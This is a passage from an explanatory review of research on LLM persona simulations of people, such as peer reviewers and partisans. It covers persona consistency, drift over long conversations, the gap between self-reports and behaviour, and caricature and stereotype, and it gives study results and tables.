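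The argument that real experiments are impossible also has limits, because conferences can and do randomise review rules, even though they cannot assign reviewers to act maliciously. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomised study of 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, in which some reviewers received automated feedback on their drafts. Those reviewers changed their scores no more than the control group did. For 2026, NeurIPS designed an experiment in which consenting reviewers work alone, with a language model, or with a model and structured guidance, and area chairs assess the reviews without knowing how each was written. Visible ratings could be tested in a similar way. A conference could show a random half of its reviewers how area chairs had graded them, then have outsiders judge whether the next reviews contained better criticism or only sounded more careful.

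Researchers can study even contagion from careless reviewers without planting any. In May 2025, ACL Rolling Review began to act against "highly irresponsible" reviewers, including those who write extremely terse reviews, so its organisers have a record of the worst cases. For each case, they could compare how much the paper's other reviewers wrote in that discussion with how much they wrote about the other papers they reviewed. If AgentReview is right about contagion, they should have written less in the discussion with the careless reviewer.

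## Whether a persona holds across questions, wordings, models and time

Two critic prompts, one in *ReviewerToo* and one for GPT-5-mini, produced reviewers of very different severity. A persona has *consistency* if its pattern of behaviour stays the same when something changes that should not matter. This section considers changes of question, wording, model and time separately, because a persona can be consistent under one change but not another.

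| Consistency between | What a consistent critic would do |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Give the same paper about the same score each time |
| Self-description and conduct | Score harshly if it describes itself as harsh |
| Tasks, wordings and models | Stay harsher than other personas when it judges a grant proposal, when "severe" replaces "harsh", or when another model plays it |
| The start and end of a long interaction | Be as harsh in its thirtieth review as in its first |

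A persona can be consistent in all four respects without behaving like a human critic. An agent could describe itself as a reviewer who gives every paper 3 out of 10, and then do so in every run, under every wording, on every model and for as long as the simulation lasts. It would still be unlike human reviewers, whose scores vary from paper to paper.

### Fifty agents with one opinion

Da Silva, Minetto and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation*, built 24 personas from combinations of gender, income, politics and personality, and ran each one as 50 agents on Qwen3-VL 8B, an image-reading model. The agents rated 50 photographs of city scenes on a five-step scale from negative to positive. For the median pairing of persona and photograph, 98% of the agents gave the same rating.

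Only 35.3% of human ratings were at either extreme of the scale, compared with 77.8% of the persona agents' ratings. Without a persona, the same model chose the extremes about 65% of the time and "neutral" 23% to 25% of the time, slightly more often than the 21% for people. The persona prompts therefore moved the ratings further from human ones, even though agents sharing a persona agreed almost completely with one another.

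The agreement means little in either study. Da Silva and colleagues set the model to pick its words with almost no randomness, so fifty agents with the same prompt were nearly identical. The autocratic chair simulated by Bai and colleagues was consistent mainly because it nearly always gave the same ruling.

### What an agent reports and what it does

Many researchers check a persona by giving the agent a personality questionnaire, which is easy to do but works only if the answers predict behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in twelve models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models completed one questionnaire on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and another on self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour to reach a goal.

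They then did four tasks adapted from psychology. A card game measured risk-taking by having them choose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carried penalties. A word-association task measured social bias. For two measures of honesty, they answered factual questions and stated their confidence before and after a review. For sycophancy, they answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion, and were scored on how often they gave in.

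When models had no assigned personality, their questionnaire answers were poor predictors of how they behaved on tasks. Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction expected from research on people, when chance would give 50%. The largest Qwen model was the only one clearly above chance, with 82% of its associations in the expected direction.

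Han and colleagues next assigned personas, using three styles of prompt. An agreeable persona should make a model give in to users more often, and a self-regulated one should make it take fewer risks. The analysis used the model's score to predict whether the persona had been in the prompt. The coefficients below are changes in log odds for a rise of one standard deviation in the score. The last column converts them into odds ratios, where 1 means that the score does not help predict whether the persona was present.

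| Persona | Score used to detect it | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-reported agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 | 37 to 81 |
| Agreeable | Sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 | 0.95 to 1.4 |
| Self-regulated | Self-reported self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 | 9 to 18 |
| Self-regulated | Risk-taking | −0.14 to 0.20 | 0.87 to 1.2 |

The assigned personas were easy to identify from questionnaire answers but hard to identify from behaviour. Risk-taking never significantly predicted the persona, and sycophancy did so only under some prompt styles. The two results are not strictly comparable, since the questionnaire analysis used all six trait scores and the behavioural analysis used only one, but that does not account for such a large difference. The difference is also unsurprising, because the persona prompt describes a trait and the questionnaire asks about the same trait,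 so a high score shows little more than that the model followed the prompt.

The Big Five describe people and may not capture how models differ from one another. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) therefore introduces a questionnaire based on the ways models' own behaviour varies. Human raters and judge models agreed fairly well about how the 25 models behaved (an average correlation of 0.51), but the models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. Self-report and behaviour converged only on verbosity. The study concerns models' default characters, not assigned personas, but it shows that the gap can't be explained just by the use of trait categories designed for people.

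Persona prompts can change behaviour. The avoidant surgical chair postponed operations even when its prompt described only traits, but those traits nearly described the choice it faced. "Agreeable" is much less closely related to changing one's answer to a moral dilemma. A persona may affect behaviour mainly when its wording is close to a description of the available actions, and an experiment with detective games supports this.

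### One persona in three stories

Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, wrote three games in which the player investigates a disease outbreak on an island, a computer fault in a company or a diamond theft in a mansion. The games share the same structure, with four stages, six locations and four kinds of action: read a document, talk to someone, run a test or move. Three models played each game under ten personas, for a total of 1,890 sessions. One persona is a skimmer, who "trusts first impressions, skims for key points" and moves on.

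The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. Agents read most in the computer game, talked most in the outbreak and tested most in the mansion. These preferences were not simply good play, because in two of the three games the favoured action was associated with lower success in two of the three models.

Personas still mattered a great deal within one game, where success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona, but they did not carry over to a different game. When Wang and colleagues tested a program trained to recognise the ten personas from behaviour, it identified the right one 31.9% of the time within the same game and 10.4% of the time in a different game, compared with 10% for guessing.

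People also adapt to their surroundings, and a sociable person may talk less when fixing a server than when investigating an outbreak. So the dominance of the story doesn't prove that the agents behave unlike people, and no people played the games for comparison. A fairer test is whether the sociable agent still talks more than other agents in the same game. Wang and colleagues measured how far each persona differed from a game's average on 16 features of behaviour, then correlated these differences between games. A persona that differed in the same way in every game would score 1. The sociable persona scored highest, at 0.44 on average, and the skimmer came second. A persona that thinks about the "big picture" scored −0.13.

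Language that maps onto actions seems to have made a persona portable. The sociable persona "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion", and talking is one of the four actions. When Wang and colleagues rewrote it in abstract terms ("dialogic sense-making", "intersubjective knowledge construction"), its score fell from 0.22 to 0.01. This 95% drop is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the original persona was not clearly consistent in that experiment. Scores above 0.33 occurred in 5% of trials with shuffled persona labels. The rewrite is also full of jargon, which alone might explain the drop. A second rewrite gives better evidence. It lowered the score of a persona that wants to examine every available resource from 0.86 to 0.37. But the same persona had ranked ninth of ten in the main comparison, so these scores can vary a lot from one set of runs to another.

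Even direct instructions had different effects in different stories. Agents told to spend at least 60% of their actions on reading, talking or testing usually did more of it, but the share they reached still differed between games by 17 to 27 percentage points.

This creates a trade-off for research on human bias. Naming actions in a persona can make it hold across settings, but it then becomes a rules persona, whose behaviour mostly shows compliance. If the description leaves the actions out, the model has room to infer something about people, but the inference may hold for only one story. The skimmer is no exception, despite its second place, because its description mentions skimming and moving on, and several of the 16 features measure how quickly and how widely an agent searches.

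### Borrowing a persona's effects from another model

When a provider retires a model, researchers who have measured how a persona changes its answers need to know whether they can reuse those measurements for another model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, using 57 attributes ranging from demographic facts to values, health and daily habits. They tested seven pairs of small open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair consists of a base model, trained only to continue text, and the same model after post-training.

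Every question has two possible answers, A and B. A persona's *effect* is the change in the log odds of answering A when one attribute changes and everything else in the prompt stays the same. A *gain* is the number by which an effect in one setting must be multiplied to give the effect in another. An invented example shows how the two fit together:

| Attribute changed | Chance of A, base model | Effect | Chance of A, trained model | Effect | Gain |
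|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious → bold | 50% → 73% | 1.0 | 50% → 88% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Woman → man | 50% → 60% | 0.4 | 50% → 55% | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Training has doubled the effect of boldness and halved the effect of gender. The single multiplier that best fits both rows is about 1.8. It predicts an effect of 1.8 for boldness, which is nearly right, and 0.7 for gender, which is more than three times too large. Similarly, in OLMo-3, one of the seven pairs, the first stage of post-training strengthened most effects but weakened those of gender.

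Zhou and colleagues estimated the gains from 181 questions and used them to predict the effects on 45 new ones. Separate gains for each attribute and type of task predicted the effects better than one shared multiplier in six of the seven pairs, but the advantage was statistically reliable only in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5. Even in those two it was modest; in OLMo-3, the typical prediction error fell from 1.05 to 1.01 in log odds. So the persona effects follow a pattern that extends to new questions, at least in some models.

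The pattern is largely specific to the model it came from. Zhou and colleagues used the gains from each of seven pairs to predict the effects in the other six, giving 42 transfers. They rescaled each borrowed pattern as a whole to suit its new model, but it still predicted worse than a single multiplier shared by all attributes in 40 of the 42 transfers, significantly so in 29.

These losses disappear if the method is also allowed to flatten the borrowed pattern towards a uniform multiplier, but there is no significant gain either, because the method can then avoid losses by ignoring most of the pattern. The borrowed patterns predicted better than shuffled versions of themselves, so they do contain some information about attributes, but too little to be useful.

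Even within one model, gains re-estimated after the prompt was reworded beat the old ones in all six pairs tested. The old pattern held up better under other changes. It still helped in four of six pairs when only the worked examples in the prompt changed, and it often held when the country mentioned changed.

The common shortcut of comparing gains without first removing their average would have missed all this. The old and new gains had a similarity of 0.97 to 0.99, mostly because both sets were large on average. With the average removed, the correlation fell to between 0.15 and 0.63. Likewise, two critic prompts can look alike because both lower scores by two points on average, even if they differ in which papers they mark down most.

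The models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the study varied single attributes, not archetypes, so its figures may not apply to a critic persona on a leading model. Strong effects seem to carry over better. On ten of the surgical cases, the autocratic rules persona raised the share of immediate operations by 37 percentage points in the original set-up, by 30 with another model as chair and by 50 with reworded rules. The direction stayed the same, but the size varied by more than half. A finding that critics score lower might therefore hold on another model, but how much lower would have to be measured again.

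In a separate comparison with survey data, Zhou and colleagues found that choosing whichever version of a model responded more to personas could make its answers fit people's worse. Adjusting how confident the model's answers were mostly removed this loss of fit, but errors remained in how groups ranked.

### A hundred rounds in character

All these tests use short exchanges. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vain hunter Gaston and the computer HAL 9000, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. In half of the dialogues, the user interviewed the character about itself. In the rest, the user made ordinary requests taken from real chatbot conversations, such as a shortbread recipe or a four-day plan for Lyon. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points and asked the same test questions after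 each cut, so they could compare early and late behaviour without generating thousands of conversations.

The models drifted from their personas in both kinds of dialogue, and faster when the user wanted a task done. Their answers to personality questions became more like those of the same model with no persona. Differences in wording also shrank, and by the end a program found 41% fewer words typical of either the persona or the baseline. Larger models drifted less, but even the largest drifted somewhat. The persona description stayed in the prompt throughout, because every dialogue fitted well within what the model could read at once.

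Luz de Araujo and colleagues use the term "persona fidelity" for the quality that declined. There are no records of HAL 9000's behaviour to compare against, so the quality is closer to what this reference calls consistency. The results still matter for simulated reviewers, because reviewing a paper is a task, and the personas weakened fastest when the model was given tasks. Starting a new conversation for each paper avoids most of the problem. If a simulation keeps thirty reviews and their discussions in a single conversation, its skimmer may end up reviewing much like the baseline, and a researcher could easily mistake the change for learning.

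### Interrogating a persona

A persona can also contradict itself. Kim, Im and colleagues (2026), in *PICON*, borrowed a method from a declassified CIA report on how the Hungarian secret police exposed false identities. Interrogators asked suspects connected questions about their lives, confronted them with outside facts and had them retell the same events.

PICON automates this with a questioning model. Each agent gets ten standard questions about age, work and family, then 40 questions that each build on earlier answers. If an agent claims to have taught a course, for example, the program searches the web for it and prompts the agent to confirm whether the result is the course it meant. The program ends by repeating the opening questions. Kim and colleagues questioned ten personas from each of eight systems and 63 real people. The table shows results for the people and five of the systems.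 Internal consistency is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, *2ab/(a + b)*, which is low if either one is low.

| Who answered | Substantive answers | Turns without a contradiction | Internal consistency | Same answers in a new session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 94% | 0.90 | – |
| Nemotron (synthetic profiles) | 71% | 97% | 0.81 | 84% |
| Character.ai (public figures) | 81% | 75% | 0.77 | 55% |
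| DeepPersona (long invented profiles) | 62% | 98% | 0.76 | 92% |
| Twin 2K 500 (built from survey answers) | 38% | 98% | 0.53 | 79% |
| Consistent LLM (trained to stay in character) | 20% | 96% | 0.31 | 31% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that no system matches people overall, and their combined score supports this. Most systems contradicted themselves less often than people did, but they lost points for dodging questions or giving irrelevant answers. Dodging can itself lower the number of contradictions, since an agent that says little has little to contradict. But even as a share of substantive answers, contradictions come to roughly 7% for people and only 3% to 5% for Nemotron, DeepPersona and Twin 2K 500. The figure for Consistent LLM is about 20%.

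People misremember dates and get tired of being asked. Some of the 63 people answered a repeated question with "I already answered that", which PICON marked as inconsistent. A simulated person who answers 50 questions without an inconsistency is therefore more consistent than a real one, and researchers who train agents towards a perfect score would make them less like people.

PICON tests facts and excludes personality and style by design, so it cannot show whether a critic stays critical. A researcher could adapt its chained questions by asking a simulated critic which flaw lowered a paper's score the most, supplying a version with that flaw fixed, and repeating the process. If the score stays the same and the critic names a new decisive flaw each time, the stated reasons did not affect the score.

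### Reminders and their limits

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tried to keep a persona from fading by repeating it. In 1,200 conversations with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the agent played a student with moderate or severe ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns. After every four, judge models rated the latest four turns for 18 symptoms, on a scale from 0 to 54.

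Some agents received a two-sentence reminder to stay in character, and others received the whole persona text again. Each type of reminder came either on a fixed schedule or when the ratings had moved too far from the first rating. In another condition, a monitoring model wrote a new instruction about the symptoms that had become weaker or stronger.

| Intervention | First rating | Last rating | Points lost | Decline slowed by |
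|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | 19.9 | – |
| Short reminder, on schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 16.0 | 22% |
| Short reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 16.0 | 27% |
| Full persona, on schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 35% |
| Full persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 13.3 | 38% |
| Instruction about specific symptoms | 26.6 | 18.9 | 7.7 | 87% |

Without intervention, nearly three quarters of the visible symptoms disappeared within 28 turns, and no intervention stopped the loss. Intervening only when signs of drift appeared worked no better overall than intervening on a fixed schedule. The last column covers only the period after the second rating, when the interventions could begin to work. Over the whole conversation, the instructions about specific symptoms reduced the loss by about 61%, still far more than any other intervention.

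The circularity argument applies to this success too. The monitor worked from the same 18 symptoms that the judges were rating, and told the agent which of them to show more or less. The agent stayed in character because it kept receiving new instructions about the behaviour being measured. This is fine for training a tutor, who needs a student that keeps presenting the same difficulties. But the agent's behaviour is no better evidence of how students with ADHD talk than the first prompt is.

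Leins and colleagues also treat the first rating as the level to preserve, which is questionable because a real student might describe several symptoms at the start of a chat and then start talking about lunch. The researchers did not record real students, so we can't tell how much of the decline came from agents losing their personas and how much came from the normal change of subject in a conversation.

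A software fault can look like persona drift. In February 2026, an always-on assistant called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, began to speak of Paul as somebody else. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) traced this to the software, which sent the persona text on the first turn of a session but left it out whenever the session resumed, while keeping the conversation history. In reconstructions with automated check-in messages, none of 20 sessions failed when the software sent the persona on every turn, and 37 of 40 failed when it did not.

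The agent could continue as Paul if a lively human conversation came just before the text disappeared, and none of 20 such sessions showed the confusion. In other sessions, the agent seemed to recover when the user corrected it, but when Fraile Navarro asked who was speaking in 18 of these, it answered as Paul in only one and identified itself as Claude in the rest. The evidence comes from one agent on one model, but it suggests an easy precaution. Anyone running a simulation over many turns can log what the software actually sends and confirm that it includes the persona.

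### Why the default character returns

The Paul persona reverted to Claude, and the fictional characters drifted towards their models' ordinary answers. "The Assistant Axis", by Lu and colleagues, offers one explanation for why personas so regularly return to the model's default behaviour.

As a model writes, each word produces a long list of numbers inside it, called activations. Lu and colleagues averaged these while a model played each of 275 roles, and again while it answered the same questions as itself. The axis is the difference between the two:

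*Assistant Axis = average activations as the default Assistant − average activations across the roles*

Any later reply can then be placed along this line by how close it is to the Assistant. In all three models they examined, the line closely matched the direction along which the roles differed most. Consultants and reviewers were near the Assistant end, and ghosts and bards were at the other. Pushing a model's activations away from the Assistant made it more likely to take on a human identity, with a name and a birthplace. Pushing harder often made its replies mystical and theatrical, so this is an imprecise way to keep a model in a role such as the skimmer.

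Lu and colleagues use "persona drift" for a model that leaves its Assistant persona and starts to behave harmfully, which is the opposite of what the term means here. They found this mostly in conversations about emotional distress or the model's own nature. Requests for code, edits and practical advice kept the model close to the Assistant persona. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how close the next reply was to that persona.

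This fits the long dialogues. A request for a shortbread recipe is the kind of message that brings out the Assistant, while a question about HAL's past encourages the model to remain HAL. But Lu and colleagues measured conversations in which the model had no assigned persona, so applying their finding here is an inference. Another explanation, which Leins and colleagues take from earlier research, is that the persona text has less influence as the conversation grows. The two explanations could both be true, since dilution would explain why a persona weakens and the axis would explain what replaces it.

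If the account is right, some archetypes should fade more than others. A careful expert reviewer is already close to the Assistant, so it can't drift much. A skimmer or a malicious reviewer starts further away, and each new paper is another bounded task that favours the default. Researchers could check this in an open model by having a skimmer and an expert each review thirty papers, once in a single conversation and once with a fresh prompt for every paper. If only the skimmer in the long conversation moves towards the Assistant end and its reviews grow longer and more careful, then the comparison of the two archetypes depends on when in the simulation it is made.

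## Stereotype and caricature: when a persona repeats what people believe

A persona can stay consistent across thirty reviews and still misrepresent the people it stands for. The model may have learned what people say about harsh critics, which may differ from how harsh critics actually review.

A stereotype is a widely held belief about how a kind of person behaves, and it may be true. For example, the belief that senior researchers review more harshly than junior ones is a stereotype if many people hold it, even if it matches review records. A caricature is a simulation that exaggerates the features thought typical of a type of person and drops the rest. A simulation can therefore repeat a false stereotype without exaggerating it, or exaggerate a true one into a caricature.

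### The right average, five times over

Suppose five generally harsh reviewers read the same paper. The invented figures below show how many points each takes off compared with the rest of the panel, and what two simulations of the reviewers might do.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Simulation with identical critics | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
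| Simulation with extreme critics | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |

The extreme critics are plainly caricatures. The identical critics are harder to judge because their average is exactly right. A researcher could use them to find how much harsh reviewers lower a paper's score on average, but would wrongly conclude that a harsh reviewer never takes off 1.5 points or more, when two of the five people did.

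Because the simulated critics are identical, the label "harsh" also predicts their scores perfectly. It is a worse predictor for real reviewers such as Reviewer A, who is harsh in general but scored this paper like everyone else. I would call the simulation accurate about the average but a caricature of the group, because it leaves out all the differences between members.

### What people write about a type

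One reason to expect stereotypes from a language model is the text it is trained on. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, point out that online text seldom records who wrote it. A passage that names a group may well be written by an outsider, so a prompt that names the group tends to produce text about its members rather than text by them.

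The argument seems to me even stronger for reviewers. If a model is trained on public ICLR reviews, its training data probably includes thousands of hurried ones, but nothing in the text marks them as hurried. The phrase "careless reviewer" appears mostly in complaints by authors, so a prompt that uses it may lead the model to reproduce the behavior authors complain about.

To test whether a persona reflects how a group actually answers or how others believe it answers, researchers need a question on which the two differ. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) provides one from American politics. On a scale of environmental attitudes from 1 to 5, 252 Republicans averaged 3.73, while 248 Democrats guessed that Republicans would average 2.16. (Republicans were much closer about Democrats, guessing 3.96 against an actual 4.15.) A simulated Republican who scores about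 3.7 therefore resembles real Republicans, while one who scores about 2.2 resembles what Democrats believe about them.

Even this comparison uses what Republicans report about themselves. Showing how they act would take a further record, such as donations or votes.

A faithful simulation can also include mistaken beliefs. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) draws on surveys in which partisans overestimated how willing the other party was to subvert democracy. A good simulation of a Democrat should make the same mistake when asked about Republicans, but a simulated Republican should not be as willing to subvert democracy as Democrats believe Republicans are.

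### Is Reviewer 2 really harsher?

A well-known joke among researchers is that the second reviewer on any paper is the hostile one, and a Facebook group called "Reviewer 2 Must Be Stopped!" had over 76,000 members by 2022. This stereotype is easy to check because journals number their reviewers.

Peterson (2020), in *Dear Reviewer 2*, used the reviewer database of the journal *Political Behavior* to test whether Reviewer 2 is harsher than other reviewers. He found no evidence that Reviewer 2 gave more negative recommendations, or was especially likely to be more than one category below the average of the manuscript's other reviewers. Reviewer 3 was more likely to be that far below the others, and Peterson joked that Reviewer 3 had let Reviewer 2 take the blame.

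*An Empirical Assessment of Reviewer 2* (Worsham, Woo and colleagues, 2022) used 2,546 reviews of manuscripts later published in the medical journal BMJ to test the belief that Reviewer 2 is harsh. At the BMJ, Reviewer 2 is whoever returns the second review. The study compared reviewers of the same manuscript, so Reviewer 2 could not look harsh just from being assigned weaker papers.

| Average per review | Reviewer 2 | Other reviewers |
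|---|---|---|
| Words | 630 | 606 |
| Negative phrases | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| Positive phrases | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Question marks | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Uses of "please" | 1.0 | 1.0 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Counting phrases is a crude way to measure harshness, and a sample of published papers omits the reviews that led to rejection. But Peterson's study used reviewers' recommendations and found the same result in another field, so the belief that the second reviewer is harsher looks false.

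This makes Reviewer 2 a useful test for language models. Researchers could give three agents the same paper and the same instructions, changing only whether the prompt calls them Reviewer 1, 2 or 3. If Reviewer 2 gave lower scores, the model would be repeating the joke, because neither the instructions nor the evidence on human reviewers supports a difference. A prompt such as "Act like a typical Reviewer 2" would be a worse test, because the phrase has come to mean a hostile referee and a harsh review might only show that the model has learned academic slang.

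The critic and the skimmer are harder to check, since nobody has established either as a real type of reviewer. Researchers can still test the separate beliefs that a persona combines, such as beliefs about who the harsh critics are. Casnici et al. (2016) studied ten years of reviews at the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* and found that senior researchers judged more harshly than junior ones, and that referees from the humanities were more generous than others. A critic persona written as an ambitious young researcher would reverse the seniority effect, at least for that journal. In *PeerCheck*, Claude gave a score of 8 more often as a PhD student than as a professor, which matches the seniority effect, but the difference was very small.

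A skimmer persona may repeat the belief that careless reviewers write short reviews. *Prevalence of Short Peer Reviews in 3 Leading General Medical Journals* found that, of 11,466 reviews of published articles, 17.1% had fewer than 200 words and 5.9% had fewer than 100. The persona's short reviews would therefore be realistic in length. But some of the short reviews in the study may have come from reviewers who read a good paper carefully and had little to add.

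### Measuring caricature without human data

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, proposed one of the first ways to measure caricature in open-ended text. The name stands for the context, model, persona and topic of a simulation. Their method needs no human answers, because it compares the model's output with two other outputs from the same model:

1. The model writes on the topic as an unspecified "person", and also writes as the persona with no topic. These texts show what the topic and the persona each contribute.
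2. A program tries to distinguish the persona's texts on the topic from the unspecified person's. Cheng and colleagues call its accuracy *individuation*. If the program does no better than chance, the persona has changed nothing and cannot be a caricature.
3. The researchers find the words that most distinguish the two comparison texts and use them to define a line from "typical of the topic" to "typical of the persona". They then measure where the simulation falls on that line, which they call *exaggeration*.

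The calculation in the last step is:

*exaggeration = (simulation − unspecified person) ÷ (persona without a topic − unspecified person)*

Each term is a text's average similarity to the persona end of the line. Suppose the unspecified person scores −0.1, the persona without a topic scores 0.4, and the simulation scores 0.2. The simulation is 0.3 above the unspecified person, and the persona without a topic is 0.5 above. The exaggeration is therefore 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6, so the simulated person writes more like someone stating an identity than someone discussing the topic.

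Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 15 personas and generated 100 texts for each combination of persona and topic. The program distinguished every persona from the unspecified person with better-than-chance accuracy. In simulated forum posts, exaggeration was highest for the non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. When asked about computers and electronics, the simulated non-binary person wrote mostly about identity, while the unspecified person wrote about computers. Broad topics such as "health" produced more exaggeration than specific ones, so asking more detailed questions may partly reduce the problem.

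The score is hard to interpret without human data for comparison. If conservatives really do bring politics into posts about health, a persona could score high because it does the same. A low score doesn't guarantee quality either, since the "woman" persona scored low but its texts still contained stereotypes, including a post praising a new vacuum cleaner.

The method would adapt easily to reviewers. A researcher could generate two reviews for comparison, one by a critic persona given no paper and one of a real paper by the model with no persona. The critic would then review the same paper, and the researcher would check which of the two its review resembles more. A critic that complains of weak baselines and limited novelty whatever it reads would score high for caricature.

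### Flattened groups

Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 participants covering 16 identities and had them answer questions both as themselves and as members of groups they did not belong to. They then checked whether four models from 2023, prompted with an identity, wrote more like people with that identity or more like outsiders imitating them.

Four models described what it is like to be a member of each group in America, and six measures of similarity gave 24 comparisons per group. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' answers than to members' own in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. The models showed no such tilt towards outsiders when judging whether a message was offensive,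 a task on which identity made little difference to anyone's answers.

Another experiment supports the training-text explanation. People often publish under their names, so a name should lead the model to draw more on text written by members of a group than a label does. When Wang and colleagues replaced "Black man" or "Black woman" with a name common in that group, the model's answers usually moved closer to those of real members. The change had less effect for White men and women.

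The models also made members of a group too alike. In 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. People had placed their own answers on the five-point scale, while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers. This might explain some of the difference, but the models' answers also varied less on measures taken directly from the text. Making GPT-4's word choice more random did not solve the problem, because its answers became incoherent before they were as varied in meaning as people's.

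Getting varied answers from personas is easier than getting answers that match those of real people. When the aim was only to get a wide range of answers, random personas with invented pets and favourite meals usually worked best, and star signs did well for one model. Giving simulated reviewers star signs might make a panel more diverse, but the differences between the reviewers would not be evidence about people.

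### Exaggerated political differences

Politics is a good subject for measuring exaggeration, because surveys record both what partisans think and what others believe they think. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared both with models' answers in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*. In the American National Election Studies, respondents place themselves and each party on scales, such as one running from government to private health insurance. The models placed the parties further apart than partisans placed themselves, and further apart than human respondents placed the parties.

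Comparing the models' answers with people's own views is a little unfair, since a party's platform may be more extreme than its voters' views. But it is harder to explain why the models exaggerated more than the human respondents did when both answered the same question about the parties.

Jeoung and colleagues borrow a formula from economics for a belief that starts from a real difference and stretches it:

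*believed average = (1 + γ) × group's real average − γ × other group's real average*

Suppose Republicans actually average 5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats average 3. If γ is 0, people's beliefs about these averages are accurate. If γ is 0.5, people believe the averages are 6 and 2, so they get the direction of the gap right but double its size. In the "kernel of truth" account, stereotypes exaggerate real differences in this way.

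Exaggeration of this kind comes from confusing what is distinctive with what is common. About 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with under 2% of the world's population, so red hair is distinctive of them even though most do not have it. A critic persona could be exaggerated in the same way. If harsh reviewers questioned a paper's novelty in 20% of their reviews and other reviewers did so in 5%, the complaint would be distinctive of harsh reviewers but absent from most of their reviews. A simulated critic that raised it every time would caricature harsh reviewers by exaggerating a real difference.

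Removing the label does not necessarily fix the problem. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) removed statements from partisan personas and measured how much more warmly the agents rated their own party than the other. Full personas exaggerated the gap, but removing enough statements reduced it below the level in human surveys. Statements based on warmth ratings mainly changed the agents' warmth ratings, which is another case of the circularity problem.

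### Do richer descriptions help?

*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, from June 2026, found evidence against the idea that a fuller description makes a persona less stereotyped than a bare label does. The study started with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, decision style and background one at a time. Each persona answered the same questions about topics such as advertising and lifestyle. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity over each persona's answers to give the persona a position in a many-dimensional space, then measured the average distance between personas.

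| Persona includes | Qwen-72B | Llama 3.2 90B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 14.38 | 14.19 | 7.81 |
| + education | 7.55 | 7.89 | 4.40 |
| + decision style | 6.33 | 7.17 | 3.51 |
| + background | 5.90 | 6.43 | 3.60 |

The study calls this shrinkage *persona manifold collapse*. Adding education alone accounted for about four fifths of the fall in Qwen-72B. Stretching the same facts from 15 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 2,000 did not consistently shrink the distances, so longer prompts were not the cause. Rewording also made little difference. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the paper's table gives 5.90 where a figure caption gives 9.79.

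These distances show that the model's internal activity differs less between richly described personas, which doesn't mean that the personas behave less like people. With only an age and a gender in the prompt, a model may rely heavily on its associations with young women or old men, so the large initial distance could reflect a caricature that extra facts weaken. Two personas could also be close overall and still differ on the one question a researcher cares about. Without a human measurement, nobody can say whether 14.38 or 5.90 is closer to the right distance.

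The study's comparison with human disagreement is therefore more important. It selected demographic groups that disagreed strongly in real data and checked whether the groups that disagreed most also differed most when models simulated them. The correlations ranged from 0.30 for a small Qwen model on political opinions to −0.37 for GPT-4o on the appeal of websites. Choosing only groups that disagree strongly leaves less variation to correlate, which would weaken the correlation even for a good simulation, but it would not normally turn a strong positive correlation negative.

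The researchers also used personas to predict whether a brand's social media post would get high or low engagement. Panels of simple age-and-gender personas were right 61.8% of the time on average, compared with 52.7% for automatically generated customer profiles, 50.7% for profiles specific to the brand and about 50% for the model with no persona. On marketing emails, the simple personas reached 70%, compared with 58.6% for the automatic profiles.

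This is decent evidence that a detailed profile can be worse than a simple one, but it does not show that detail is harmful in general. GPT-5.2 generated the customer profiles using web searches, and the researchers checked only that they were plausible, so the extra detail largely described a model-generated typical customer rather than a real one. The profiles also described people the brand wanted to attract, while a panel of mixed ages and genders may be closer to the people who see a post.

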